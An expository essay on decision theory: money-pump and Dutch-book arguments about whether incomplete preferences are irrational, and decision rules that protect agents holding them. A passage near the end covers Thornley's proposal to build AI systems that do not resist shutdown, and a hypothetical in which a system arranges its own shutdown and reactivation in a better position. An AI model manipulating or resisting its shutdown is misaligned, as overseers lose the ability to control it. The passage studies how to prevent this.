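The clarinettist can refuse the recruiter's first swap without going against any of her preferences, so she never has to pay the $20. To show that the preferences themselves are at fault, Gustafsson wants a series of offers in which rationality requires her to pay. He builds one from the advice to refuse the first swap as a precaution, which is the same advice that protects her in the two-swap case.

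### A rule of caution

Gustafsson turns this advice into a rule he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent knows that she can either take X now or go on to a choice between Y and X−, a soured version of X. If she prefers X to X− and doesn't prefer Y to X−, the rule requires her to take X.

In the two swaps, X is the clarinettist's law contract, A. She can keep it, or she can accept the first swap and then choose between A− and the orchestra seat, B. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so the rule requires her to keep A. If she did prefer B to A−, the rule wouldn't apply, because she could count on herself to choose B.

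To derive the rule, Gustafsson supposes that the clarinettist accepts the first swap and that nothing is wrong with her beliefs or preferences. He then considers what would follow if she accepted the second swap as well:

1. She would have turned down A and ended with A−. Following Broome, he assumes that this is irrational for anyone who knows what offers are coming.
2. At least one of her two choices would then be irrational, by the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
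3. It wouldn't be the second swap. By then she can have only A− or B, and she doesn't prefer B. This step relies on decision-tree separability.
4. So it would be the first swap. But whether it is rational to accept that swap can't depend on what she will in fact do afterwards, so accepting it is irrational even if she stops there and keeps B. Gustafsson calls this premise the Principle of Future-Choice Independence.

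The fourth premise excludes only the influence of what she actually does later, so her beliefs about her later choices may still matter. In 2016 Gustafsson held that accepting the first swap was irrational if she went on to take A−, but permissible if she kept B. He now rejects that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on something that hasn't happened yet.

The argument depends mostly on separability. Without it, we know only that a clarinettist who ends with A− made a mistake somewhere. Someone could reply that accepting B was fine, and that her mistake was taking A− after she had given up A. Separability rules out that reply, so the mistake must be the first swap.

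Gustafsson also defends a more general rule, precautionary backward induction, with an argument he considers slightly less conclusive. The agent lists every outcome each option could lead to if she makes no irrational choice afterwards. It is irrational for her to choose option X over option Y if she prefers some possible outcome of Y to some possible outcome of X, and she prefers no possible outcome of X to any possible outcome of Y. If the clarinettist accepts the first swap, she could end up with A−, which she likes less than A, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to A.

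### When both choices are risky

Neither rule helps her when the recruiter lets her pick either contract and then offers a soured version of the other. Gustafsson calls this the Dual-Souring Money Pump and credits it to Peter Hammond. If she picks law, she risks ending up with B−, the orchestra contract less $20, when she could have had B, and if she picks the orchestra, she risks ending up with A− when she could have had A. Caution counts equally against both choices, so it doesn't rule out either one.

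But this exploits her no more reliably than Cantwell's three doors do. If she arrives with A, she pays for the contract she brought in only one of the four possible endings. For a forcing pump, the recruiter needs a series of offers in which caution requires her to pay.

### Four offers

Gustafsson calls his solution the Precaution Money Pump. The recruiter makes up to four offers, stopping when the clarinettist accepts one. A−− is the law contract less $40. She prefers each contract to its soured versions, but none of these fees is large enough to make her prefer law to the orchestra or the orchestra to law.

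| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and keep the law contract | She ends with A− | She keeps A and hears offer 2 |
| 2. Pay $40 and keep the law contract | She ends with A−− | She keeps A and hears offer 3 |
| 3. The orchestra contract in exchange for A | She ends with B | She keeps A and hears offer 4 |
| 4. The orchestra contract less $20 in exchange for A | She ends with B− | She ends with A |

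She can keep A for free by refusing four times. To see why she doesn't, we start from the last offer.

At offer 4 she can have A or B−. She has a preferential gap between them, so she might take either.

At offer 3 she can have B for certain. If she refuses, she will end up with A or B−. She prefers B to B−, and she doesn't prefer A to either, so the cautious choice is to take B.

At offer 2 she can pay $40 and stay in law, or refuse and take the orchestra seat at the next offer. The $40 isn't enough to settle that choice, so she might do either.

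At offer 1 she can pay $20 and stay in law. If she refuses, she might end up paying $40 to stay in law or joining the orchestra. She prefers paying $20 to paying $40, and she doesn't prefer the orchestra to either. So the cautious choice is to pay the $20.

The clarinettist has paid for a contract she already held, which the Principle of Unexploitability forbids. Refusing would also have been irrational, so her preferences have put her in a position where she must violate some requirement of rationality. Gustafsson concludes from Preferential Invulnerability that her preferences are irrational.

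The argument relies on caution at offers 3 and 1, but caution doesn't protect the contract she started with at either one. At offer 3 it protects B, which she has never held, and at offer 1 it protects A−, the contract minus the fee. A rule against paying an exploiter for what you started with would support neither step, so the argument depends on Broome's broader principle, which applies whether or not you started with the thing you turned down.

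### Trust after an irrational choice

Unlike the upfront pump, this one isn't BI-terminating, because the clarinettist may refuse offer 2 and would then face offer 3. Gustafsson can nonetheless defend the result with the same kind of proof by contradiction, and on the same weak assumption about trust:

1. Suppose she could refuse the first three offers without being irrational. She might then take either contract at offer 4. Knowing this at offer 3, she would be irrational to refuse B, which contradicts the supposition.
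2. Suppose she could refuse the first two offers without being irrational. By the previous step, she would take B at offer 3, so at offer 2 she might either pay the $40 or refuse. Knowing this at offer 1, she would be irrational not to pay the $20. This is another contradiction.
3. Suppose she could refuse offer 1 without being irrational. By the previous step, it would then be irrational to refuse offer 2, so she would pay the $40. Knowing this at offer 1, she would be choosing between paying $20 and paying $40 for the same contract, and it would be irrational to refuse. This contradicts the supposition too.

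So it is irrational to refuse offer 1. The last step does not itself rely on caution, since anyone would rather pay $20 than $40, but it depends on the two steps before it, which do.

The loss can become large. If small differences in money don't change her preferences, the recruiter can threaten her with a long run of these series, each with slightly smaller payments than the one before, and begin by asking for a large sum in exchange for going away.

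The whole argument has more premises than the one against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson lists ten, compared with six for cycles.

### An agent who knows what she will choose

Some people with a preferential gap know how they would choose between the options they can't rank. Suppose that when the clarinettist can't rank two contracts, she always keeps the one she has, and she is certain that she will go on doing so. At offer 4 she would keep A. Offer 3 is then a choice between B and A, and again she would keep A. Offer 2 is a choice between A−− and A, offer 1 is a choice between A− and A, and she prefers A in both cases. Ordinary backward induction therefore requires her to refuse to pay, and she seems to need no precaution.

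Gustafsson replies that he derived the rule of caution without assuming anything about what the agent believes she will do. If the premises are plausible for an agent who is unsure what she will do, they should be just as plausible for one who is certain. He suspects that the objection seems strong because people confuse it with the claim that an agent who is certain to follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to break it. That claim would block the argument, but it conflicts with separability.

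This reply doesn't settle the matter, because if caution gives the wrong answer for a clarinettist who is certain how she will choose, then at least one of the premises is false of her. Suppose that, in the two-swap case, she is certain, with good reason, that she would keep B. As far as she can tell, accepting the first swap just means exchanging A for B, which she may do if it is the only swap on offer. If she later surprises herself and takes A−, it is hard to see what was wrong with her first choice, given what she believed at the time.

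The premise to doubt may be the one about ending with a soured version of what you turned down. It requires the agent to know which offers are coming, but it doesn't require her to have any idea how she will respond. One could restrict it to agents who had reason to think they might end with the soured version. Caution would then apply to a clarinettist who has no idea what she will do at offer 4, but not to one who knows. Gustafsson could answer that anyone who understands the offers knows that she may take the soured contract. But she can know that she is free to take it and still be sure that she won't.

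The rule is very strict even for an agent who isn't sure what she will do later. Suppose the clarinettist thinks that if she refuses offer 3, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she will take B− at offer 4, and that otherwise she will keep A. If she were indifferent between A and B, this small risk might be a good reason to take B, since any slight disadvantage can break a tie. But she has a gap in her preferences, which the rule seems to treat as indifference. Taking $20 off one of the contracts doesn't settle her choice between them, so it would be odd if a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing that $20 did.

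The strict derivation doesn't use probabilities, so this objection doesn't show which of its steps is wrong. It is a stronger objection to the informal case for precautionary backward induction, in which a possible downside counts against an option that has no upside. The fact that refusing B can't lead to anything she prefers is a weak reason to take B if she can't rank A against B.

### Making the harmless choice later

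The clarinettist might also say that she doesn't need protection from offer 4, because she can refuse it when it comes. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a policy like this, under which an agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down.

Gustafsson accepts that she can refuse but asks what reason she would have. Even if she planned from the start to keep A, she didn't prefer that plan to one ending with B−. Presumably she passed over B− only because she could have had B instead, and by offer 4 she can no longer have B. That lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and she has no more reason to let it influence her than any other sunk cost. She may choose A, but she would not be irrational to choose B−.

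In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson adds that a good memory doesn't help her, because what she remembers gives her no reason to refuse. He also says that she can't justify a policy of refusing merely by saying that it protects her from money pumps, since having complete preferences would protect her too.

Gustafsson calls such a policy the Conservative Approach to resolute choice, on which you stick to a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He accepts that his argument against incomplete preferences would fail if rationality required this. He also accepts that the approach never requires anyone to choose against a preference, so his main objection to the resolute candidate in the dean's office doesn't apply to it.

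The appeal to sunk costs shows that the clarinettist may take B− at offer 4, since she gives up nothing that she prefers to it and could still have. But she may equally well refuse it. The candidate in the upfront pump pays $20 to avoid a trade that her preferences would later require her to make, whereas the clarinettist pays to avoid a choice that her preferences would merely allow. To show that she must pay, Gustafsson has to treat anything she could do without being irrational as a danger to guard against, even if she has no intention of doing it.

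### Gaps that survive a fee on either side

The recruiter's four offers also depend on the clarinettist being unable to rank the contracts when either one carries a fee. The two swaps put a fee only on the law contract, but with four offers she must be unable to rank B against A−− and unable to rank A against B−. If a $20 fee on the orchestra contract made her prefer law, she would keep A at offer 4, so she would have no danger to avoid at offer 3.

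By definition, a preferential gap survives some souring of at least one of the options. Gustafsson also assumes that rationality requires these gaps to be symmetric, so that a gap that survives some souring of one option also survives some souring of the other. He reasons that the agent is perplexed about how the two options compare, and that if the perplexity is great enough for the gap to survive when one option is made worse, it should also be great enough when the other is.

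This seems right for most familiar examples. *There are no coherence theorems* describes someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to either option, or subtracting one, might well leave the person as undecided as before. Symmetry also fits Rabinowicz's picture of a gap as indecision between several complete rankings. Suppose the clarinettist is undecided between a ranking that puts A above B and one that puts B above A, each by some margin. A small enough fee on either contract will then leave both rankings unchanged. The recruiter can make his fees as small as he likes, because the argument doesn't depend on how much she loses.

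There may be exceptions. Someone might be unable to compare existing with never existing, and it is hard to say what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson replies that such cases don't matter if the theory covers only outcomes that could come up in the agent's decisions.

A failure to respond to small fees may not always indicate a gap in preferences. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) distinguish three arguments that infer incomplete preferences from the fact that a small change to an option doesn't settle the choice, and identify the conditions of rationality each inference needs. They find that these arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice, and suggest that the arguments may reveal one only if the preferences are in fact complete.

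Gustafsson would use a version of the four offers against the traveller who ignored a dollar's difference in the price of a trip to Boston, even though that traveller had complete preferences. So the pump depends on small fees making no difference to the agent's choice, whether we describe the agent as indifferent or as having a gap in their preferences.

### Gaps and caution together

To see what makes the clarinettist pay, we can change one thing about her at a time. Suppose first that she is as cautious as before but has an orderly ranking. If she clearly prefers law, she refuses all four offers and keeps A. If she clearly prefers the orchestra, she refuses the first two and takes B. If she is indifferent between A and B, and any fee breaks the tie, she refuses to pay and ends up with A or B. In each case she follows the rule of caution and loses nothing.

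If she has her gap but isn't cautious, she can refuse all four offers without ever acting against a preference. She might still pay by accident, as she might in the two swaps, but she doesn't have to. Only a clarinettist with both the gap and the caution has to pay.

The pump therefore shows that an agent who has such gaps and is cautious in this way can't always avoid paying for what she could have kept. Gustafsson concludes that the gaps are irrational because he thinks rationality requires everyone to be this cautious. If he is right, the clarinettist must keep the caution and give up the gap. Someone who finds it more obvious that she may be unable to rank two careers than that she must guard against her own harmless freedom will reject the caution instead, and the four offers give no reason not to.

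Gustafsson thinks a person can have complete preferences without forming an opinion about every possible pair of options. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if you compared them, and he likens a person with complete preferences to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without having stored all the answers. This explains how the clarinettist could have preferences between options she has never thought about, but she has already compared law with the orchestra and still can't rank them.

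## Decision rules that protect an agent with incomplete preferences

In the four-offer pump, the clarinettist pays $20 at the start to avoid the risk that she will refuse the orchestra seat, B, and then accept the same seat with a $20 fee, B−. A rule that stopped her from accepting B− after refusing B would remove that risk. Philosophers and economists have proposed several such rules. Each settles choices that her preferences leave open, so she can follow it without going against a preference.

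### Keeping what you hold

The simplest rule is to keep what you have unless you strictly prefer what is on offer. The economist Truman Bewley proposed it for people with incomplete preferences and called it inertia. If the clarinettist follows this rule, she refuses to pay the recruiter $20 or $40 to stay in law, because she prefers A to A− and A−−. She also refuses B and B−, because she doesn't prefer either to A, so she still has A after all four offers.

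If an agent's strict preferences are transitive, inertia protects it from every series of trades that would leave it with a soured version of what it started with:

1. The agent accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers the new holding to the old one. By transitivity, if it makes any trades at all, it strictly prefers its final holding to its first.
2. A pump that started with A and ended with A− would therefore require the agent to prefer A− to A. But it prefers A to A−, and a strict preference can't run both ways.

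The agent doesn't need to know which offers are coming, predict its own choices, or remember anything except what it now holds.

The candidate in the dean's office can follow the same rule and still lose her money. Each of the dean's original offers gives her something she prefers to what she holds at the time, so inertia tells her to accept all three. But her preferences aren't transitive, so the first step of the proof fails. (The proof doesn't need full transitivity, only the absence of cycles. If a chain of accepted trades led from A to A−, the agent's preference for A over A− would close the circle.)

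### Status quo bias

People often behave as if they followed inertia. They tend to stay with an option because they already have it (status quo bias), and they ask for more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one (the endowment effect). The usual explanation is loss aversion: people mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that these habits are consequences of rationality, not violations of it. An agent who can't rank two options protects itself from harm by keeping what it has until someone offers it something clearly better.

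The resulting choices can look cyclic. The clarinettist keeps A− when the recruiter offers B, and keeps B when he offers A. Someone who read her preferences off these choices would conclude that she prefers A− to B and B to A, although she prefers A to A−. But nobody can pump her, because she made the choices by refusing trades. Mandler adds that a single set of judgments can explain everything such an agent chooses over time, so we don't need to suppose that its preferences change whenever its holdings do.

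Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model*, extends the rule to choices from several options. Someone who has one insurance policy and is considering two others will switch to one of them only if she prefers it to her own and doesn't prefer the other to it. If she has no insurance, she will buy a policy only if she prefers it to at least one other and prefers no other to it. If she can't rank any of them against each other, she puts off the decision. Gerasimou reports that in experiments between 20% and 45% of people put off such choices, though most of that evidence comes from hypothetical questionnaires. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, used real goods and let some people pay a small cost to defer. When those people did choose, they were generally more consistent than people who had to choose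 every time.

Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025) argue in *Choices without preferences* that the endowment effect has more to do with how people act when their preferences don't settle a choice than with loss aversion, though loss aversion might still be the cause. They tested this by showing 470 students a picture of a university mug. Some imagined owning the mug and gave the lowest price at which they would sell it, and others gave the highest price they would pay for it. The rest imagined having neither the mug nor the money and choosing one. Half of these gave the amount above which they would take the money, and half gave the amount below which they would take the mug.

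| Question | Average cutoff |
|---|---|
| Sell the mug for anything above | $11.23 |
| Buy the mug for anything below | $7.02 |
| Take the money if it is above | $9.50 |
| Take the mug if the money is below | $7.36 |

Loss aversion can explain the first gap, but it doesn't obviously explain the second, because these students had no mug to lose. If students couldn't say whether the mug was worth more or less than about $8, they may have been reluctant to commit to either answer. The gap between sellers and buyers was about twice as large, so ownership may matter too, but the difference between the two gaps wasn't statistically significant. The choices were also hypothetical, so the study is better evidence of what people will say than of what they will trade.

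### What inertia can cost

Suppose the clarinettist starts with A−, the law contract less $20. The recruiter offers her B and tells her that if she accepts, he will offer her A in exchange for B. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so under inertia she declines. She ends up with A−, although two trades would have given her A.

She still has what she came with and the recruiter has gained nothing, so nobody has exploited her. But she has missed a guaranteed improvement that she knew about. If the recruiter had offered A and B at the same time, she would have taken A, since she prefers A to A− and doesn't prefer B to A. She misses A only because she would have to accept B first, and she can't rank B against A−.

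Sher and colleagues used computer simulations to compare inertia with other ways of making choices that an agent's preferences don't settle. Each simulated trader held two goods, and each good had two qualities, scored from 0 to 1. A trader preferred one good to another only if it was at least as good on both qualities and better on one. In each of 50 rounds, the trader could swap one of its goods for a random new one. When its preferences didn't settle the choice, the inertial trader kept what it had, and a second kind chose at random. A third kind treated its earlier choices as precedents and followed them, choosing at random only when they implied nothing.

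Over a million runs, traders who followed inertia often did better than those who chose at random, and almost never did worse. Traders who remembered all their precedents never did worse than those who followed inertia, but did clearly better in only 0.34% of runs. When they had a 1% chance of forgetting each precedent in each round, the traders who followed inertia sometimes did better, and at 10% the advantage of inertia was much larger.

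The rare gains from following precedents probably came from combinations of trades. For example, a trader holding A− and B might swap A− for a slightly improved B, and then swap the original B for A. It would have no preference about either swap on its own, but the two together would leave it with a better version of both goods. However, the traders didn't know what offers were coming, so the simulations provide little evidence about how much inertia would hurt an agent like the clarinettist, who knows about the recruiter's second offer.

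### Nothing worse than what you turned down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, defends the policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. In the recruiter's original two swaps, this policy leaves the clarinettist with A or B, whereas inertia would have kept her in law.

Thornley argues that this policy never makes an agent act against a preference, given three assumptions: its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the clarinettist turns down A and later has to choose between two contracts, X and Y. The policy forbids X because she likes it less than A, so she must take Y. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, she would like Y less than A too. She would have foreseen that both contracts were worse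 than A and kept A, so she can't prefer X to Y.

In the four-offer pump, the policy stops her from taking B− at offer 4 because she has already turned down B, so she keeps A. At offer 3, the policy allows her to take B or keep A. At offer 2, it doesn't allow her to pay $40, because she has already turned down the chance to pay $20. If she refuses to pay at offer 1, she will therefore end up with A or B.

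The policy allows her to pay the $20 at offer 1, since she hasn't turned anything down yet. But if breaking the policy later would be irrational, Gustafsson's general rule of caution now requires her to refuse. Refusing might get her A, which she prefers to A−, and can't get her anything she likes less than A−. The rule had required her to pay only because it counted choices that the policy excludes.

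Thornley gives a stronger rule in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell. He calls it Caprice, after a similar rule that Brian Weatherson proposed for people who can't settle on one set of probabilities. The agent considers every available sequence of trades and excludes any whose result is worse than the result of another. It may then pick any of the remaining sequences, at random if it likes. (If the agent is undecided between several complete rankings, one result is worse than another if no ranking puts it higher and at least one puts it lower.)

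Caprice forbids the clarinettist to pay the $20, because she could get A by refusing every offer. It also forbids her to stay with A− when she could trade it for B and then trade B for A. Once she has B, she may keep it, since she doesn't prefer A to B. She might therefore not get A, but she won't end up with something worse than she could have had.

### A formal version

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves more general results about a rule of this kind. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An agent that follows inertia can be unexploitable without being opportunistic, like the clarinettist when she stays with A−.

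Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first eliminates every option it likes less than another. It then eliminates any option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this until no more can be removed. For example, if the clarinettist eliminates A− because A is available, she must also eliminate a teaching job that she considers exactly as good as A−, even if she can't rank that job against A.

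Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's version for series of choices, adds a way to break ties. At each step, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable given what it can still get, then avoids any of them whose result is worse than that of a plan available earlier. When the recruiter offers the second swap, A− and B are both acceptable, but A− is worse than A, which was available at the start, so the clarinettist keeps B.

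The results assume that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that they contain no cycle in which the agent weakly prefers each option to the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. The condition allows preferential gaps and even some failures of transitivity, but it excludes the candidate in the dean's office. Bradley shows that Strong Maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if preferences meet this condition.

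Petersen shows that an agent that meets the condition and knows all the coming offers can be opportunistic even if it chooses naively, picking an acceptable outcome and heading towards it without predicting its later choices. Any plan acceptable at the start stays acceptable, and no new plan becomes acceptable along the way. This is also true when chance events affect the outcome, provided their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses backward induction doesn't need that restriction. The extra tie-break is still necessary, because an agent that combined backward induction with Strong Maximality alone could miss a sure gain.

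The results of these rules for the clarinettist are:

| Rule | Two swaps, starting with A | Four offers, starting with A | B and then A, starting with A− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | A | A | A− |
| Thornley's policy alone | A or B | A, B or A− | A, B or A− |
| Caprice or Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | A or B | A or B |

### Is she required to follow the rule?

Suppose a colleague of the clarinettist has the same preferences and also holds A, but hears only the recruiter's last offer, to trade A for B−. He may accept. Under Thornley's policy, the clarinettist must refuse the same trade because she turned down B a few minutes ago. A rational requirement to refuse would breach decision-tree separability, since B is no longer available to either of them.

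Gustafsson argues that the Conservative Approach, which is to stick to a plan unless you prefer not to, conflicts with separability only if it is a requirement of rationality, and not if it merely describes what some agents do. He admits that taking B− would make the clarinettist's earlier refusal of B look irrational, but he thinks this doesn't affect whether it is rational to take B− now. He credits the approach to a 1995 paper by Rabinowicz, but he isn't sure that Rabinowicz thought it irrational to depart from it. Rabinowicz stressed that it is rational for agents to expect to follow it.

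That weaker claim may be enough for some purposes. Gustafsson asks whether incomplete preferences are irrational, and he can fairly ask what reason the clarinettist has to refuse B−. Thornley asks whether capable artificial agents will end up with complete preferences, which depends partly on whether an agent can reliably avoid losses while keeping its preferences incomplete. A designer could build in the policy whether or not rationality requires it, and the agent may keep to the policy even if abandoning it wouldn't be irrational.

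Inertia is less open to this objection because what the clarinettist holds is a fact about her present situation, so she can follow the rule without giving any weight to options she has lost. But separability doesn't give her a reason to favour what she holds either, so inertia is also easier to defend as a policy than as a requirement.

### Offers she doesn't know about

Unlike inertia, the rules that avoid the mistake with A− require information about future trades. If the clarinettist didn't know that the recruiter would offer her A after B, she couldn't know that declining B meant missing A. Wentworth objects to Caprice because an agent can think carefully about the future and still not know which trades it will be able to make. He also thinks small decision trees are a poor model of the situations that real agents face.

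Thornley replies that the rule can account for uncertainty. Suppose the clarinettist holds A− and thinks there is a 50% chance that the recruiter will offer A after B. If she would certainly accept A, then taking B gives her an equal chance of A and B. If she prefers that gamble to A−, she should accept B, and if she has no preference between them, she may accept or decline. She might decline and later learn that the recruiter would have offered A. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that turns out to win.

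Unforeseen events are harder to deal with. Suppose she gives up A for B, and then the orchestra closes. The recruiter can now offer her only the law contract with a $20 fee or a $40 fee. Thornley's policy forbids both, because she likes both less than the contract she gave up, but she should obviously take the one with the smaller fee. His proof avoids this problem by assuming that she knew what was coming. Petersen has a version of his rule for agents who discover new possibilities as they go. He points out that such agents sometimes make choices they will regret, but that agents with complete preferences do too.

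### The pizza contract

Even if these rules protect an agent from loss, it might end up acting as though its preferences were complete. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents have an incentive to complete their preferences. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these scores for each topping:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
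| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Two people share a pizza and will have a few chances to swap it for another, chosen at random. Considered as a single agent, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and either of those. They follow inertia, accepting a swap only if both prefer the new pizza, so either of them can veto a swap.

Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract. John agrees to let them swap mushroom for anchovy, and in return David agrees to let them swap anchovy for pepperoni. The contract gives them a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

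A simplified case shows what they gain. Suppose there are two equally likely evenings. On one they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. They have four possible plans:

| Plan | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

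By accepting both swaps instead of refusing both, they keep the same chance of ending up with anchovy and get pepperoni in place of mushroom, so both do better. If one kind of offer were more common than the other, the contract could change the chance of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have each promise take effect at random, with probabilities chosen to keep anchovy as likely as it was before. Then the contract only moves some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both parties prefer.

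Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with this pattern of preferences has an incentive to complete them, for example by modifying itself. They acknowledge that the argument isn't fully general, because it assumes that David and John agree about how likely each offer is, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They think the second assumption could suit a system whose preferences were set beforehand by a designer, evolution or training.

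Thornley replies that the contract helps only because the veto is short-sighted. A pair who followed Caprice would avoid refusing both swaps even without the contract. He also shows that completing an agent's preferences may not help even when the agent is short-sighted. Suppose the clarinettist picks law with probability *p*, and otherwise picks the orchestra. Two situations are equally likely. In one, picking the orchestra would have let her switch later to a better law contract. In the other, picking law would have let her switch later to a better orchestra contract. Her chance of missing an improvement is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever *p* is, so a designer wouldn't reduce it by making her always choose law or always choose the orchestra.

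But Caprice may itself lead to something like complete preferences. In the pizza case, it permits three plans, and each fits a complete ranking of the three toppings that keeps pepperoni above mushroom. Accepting both swaps fits pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. Accepting only anchovy fits a ranking with anchovy at the top, and accepting only pepperoni fits one with anchovy at the bottom. Caprice excludes refusing both swaps, which fits only a ranking that puts mushroom above pepperoni, although David and John both prefer pepperoni. Once they have settled on a plan, someone who watched them trade might never notice the gap in their preferences.

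### Permitted, required and chosen

Petersen answers that we shouldn't confuse what an agent chooses with what its preferences require. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water in the other direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can tell which one it will reach, but this doesn't mean it preferred that one, and it could have gone the other way.

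A complete ranking also could not predict all the choices such an agent might make. Suppose the clarinettist may choose either the law contract or the orchestra contract. To represent this with complete preferences, we would have to call her indifferent between them. We would then predict that she would choose the orchestra if the recruiter added a small bonus to it, but she might still choose law.

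This argument depends on the agent knowing its decision tree. When it doesn't, Petersen finds that the rule can force a choice between options the agent can't rank. For example, if the clarinettist has turned down A and unexpectedly faces a choice between A− and B, the rule requires her to choose B. But suppose there are no chance events and the options divide into groups, such as law contracts and orchestra contracts, with the agent able to rank options only within a group. Petersen proves that the rule then never forces the agent to choose one group's best option over another's, however many choices it faces. And if the new choices involve no new outcomes, the rule doesn't narrow the agent's choices at all.

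In a comment on Petersen's essay, Wentworth objects that this doesn't address his worry, because an agent that picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete has completed them immediately instead of gradually. Petersen answers that it hasn't, because the other plans were equally acceptable when the agent chose. The pizza case suggests they can both be right. Before David and John choose a plan, nothing settles which complete ranking their choices will fit, but after they choose, their choices fit one. Which fact matters more depends on why we want an agent with preferential gaps.

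### The shutdown button

Thornley wants such gaps in AI systems so that they don't resist shutdown. Under his 2023 proposal, an AI system can prefer one outcome to another if it is shut down at the same time in both, but has a preferential gap if the shutdown times differ. Its preferences would then give it no reason to sacrifice anything to hasten or delay a shutdown. His 2025 version, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, keeps this idea (POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories") and adds conditions under which the system ignores how likely each shutdown time is. If avoiding losses led the system to complete its preferences, it might come to care about when it was shut down. Another commenter on Petersen's essay describes a version of the A− example in which the system is running, could let itself be shut down, and has arranged to be switched on again later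 in a better position. Petersen's rule forbids it to keep running, since a better outcome is available, so it has to begin by getting itself shut down. Petersen replies that the rule still doesn't determine whether the system should end up running or shut down, and that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements, which he had not yet combined with his own rule. A system following inertia would miss the better position, but it would not interfere with the shutdown button.

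## Dutch books and the right to refuse a bet

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss at the agent's own odds. Philosophers use Dutch books to argue that a rational agent's credences, or degrees of belief, obey the laws of probability. The argument usually assumes that the agent will take either side of a bet at the odds it names. An agent that is free to refuse one side escapes some of these books. But an agent that is free to refuse both sides can miss a guaranteed profit, and Adam Elga has argued that this makes it irrational.

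### One price for buying and selling

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s tied credences to the prices of bets. According to Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments*, you have credence *p* in a proposition if and only if you place a value of *pS* on a bet that pays *S* if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. For example, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth $0.60 to someone whose credence in rain is 0.6.

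De Finetti turned this into a procedure for measuring belief. As Wheeler explains in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, you name a price for each ticket, and an opponent then decides how many tickets to trade and whether you buy or sell them. The trades are hypothetical, but within the procedure you cannot decline them, so it is like compulsory exchange except that you set the price.

Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the laws of probability require the two credences to add up to 1. Here is what happens to two agents whose credences don't:

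| Credences in rain and no rain | If the agent buys both tickets | If the agent sells both tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Pays $1.20, receives $1, loses $0.20 | Receives $1.20, pays $1, gains $0.20 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | Pays $0.80, receives $1, gains $0.20 | Receives $0.80, pays $1, loses $0.20 |

In de Finetti's procedure, the opponent decides whether each agent buys or sells the bets, so both agents lose. If the agents may only buy, the one with credences of 0.6 still loses, but the one with credences of 0.4 does not. Without the duty to sell, this argument still rules out credences that add up to more than 1, but not credences that add up to less.

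Exploiting other violations requires the agent to both buy and sell. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 in rain, 0.2 in snow, and 0.5 in rain or snow, and knows that it won't both rain and snow. The opponent sells the agent a ticket on "rain or snow" for $0.50 and buys separate tickets on rain and snow from the agent for $0.20 each. Whatever the weather, the payouts cancel and the agent is $0.10 poorer. An agent that could refuse to sell would avoid this loss too.

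The Dutch book theorem generalises these examples. If an agent's prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Hájek stresses that the argument also needs the converse, that no such set exists if the prices obey the laws. Otherwise, agents who obey the laws might be open to a Dutch book too. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955.

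### Refusing to buy

As Lewis and Hájek both note, even the agent with credences of 0.6 can keep its money if it is allowed to refuse to deal with the bookmaker. It may also have a practical reason to refuse. The blog post *shady gambles* (2008) recommends being wary of bets that other people are keen to offer, though it sets this worry aside by supposing that a random process determined the terms.

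As with money pumps, the agent's ability to refuse a bet doesn't settle whether its own valuations require it to accept. The agent is indifferent at $0.60, so a bookmaker might offer each ticket for $0.59. Each ticket is a bargain when considered alone, but an agent that bought both would lose $0.18 overall.

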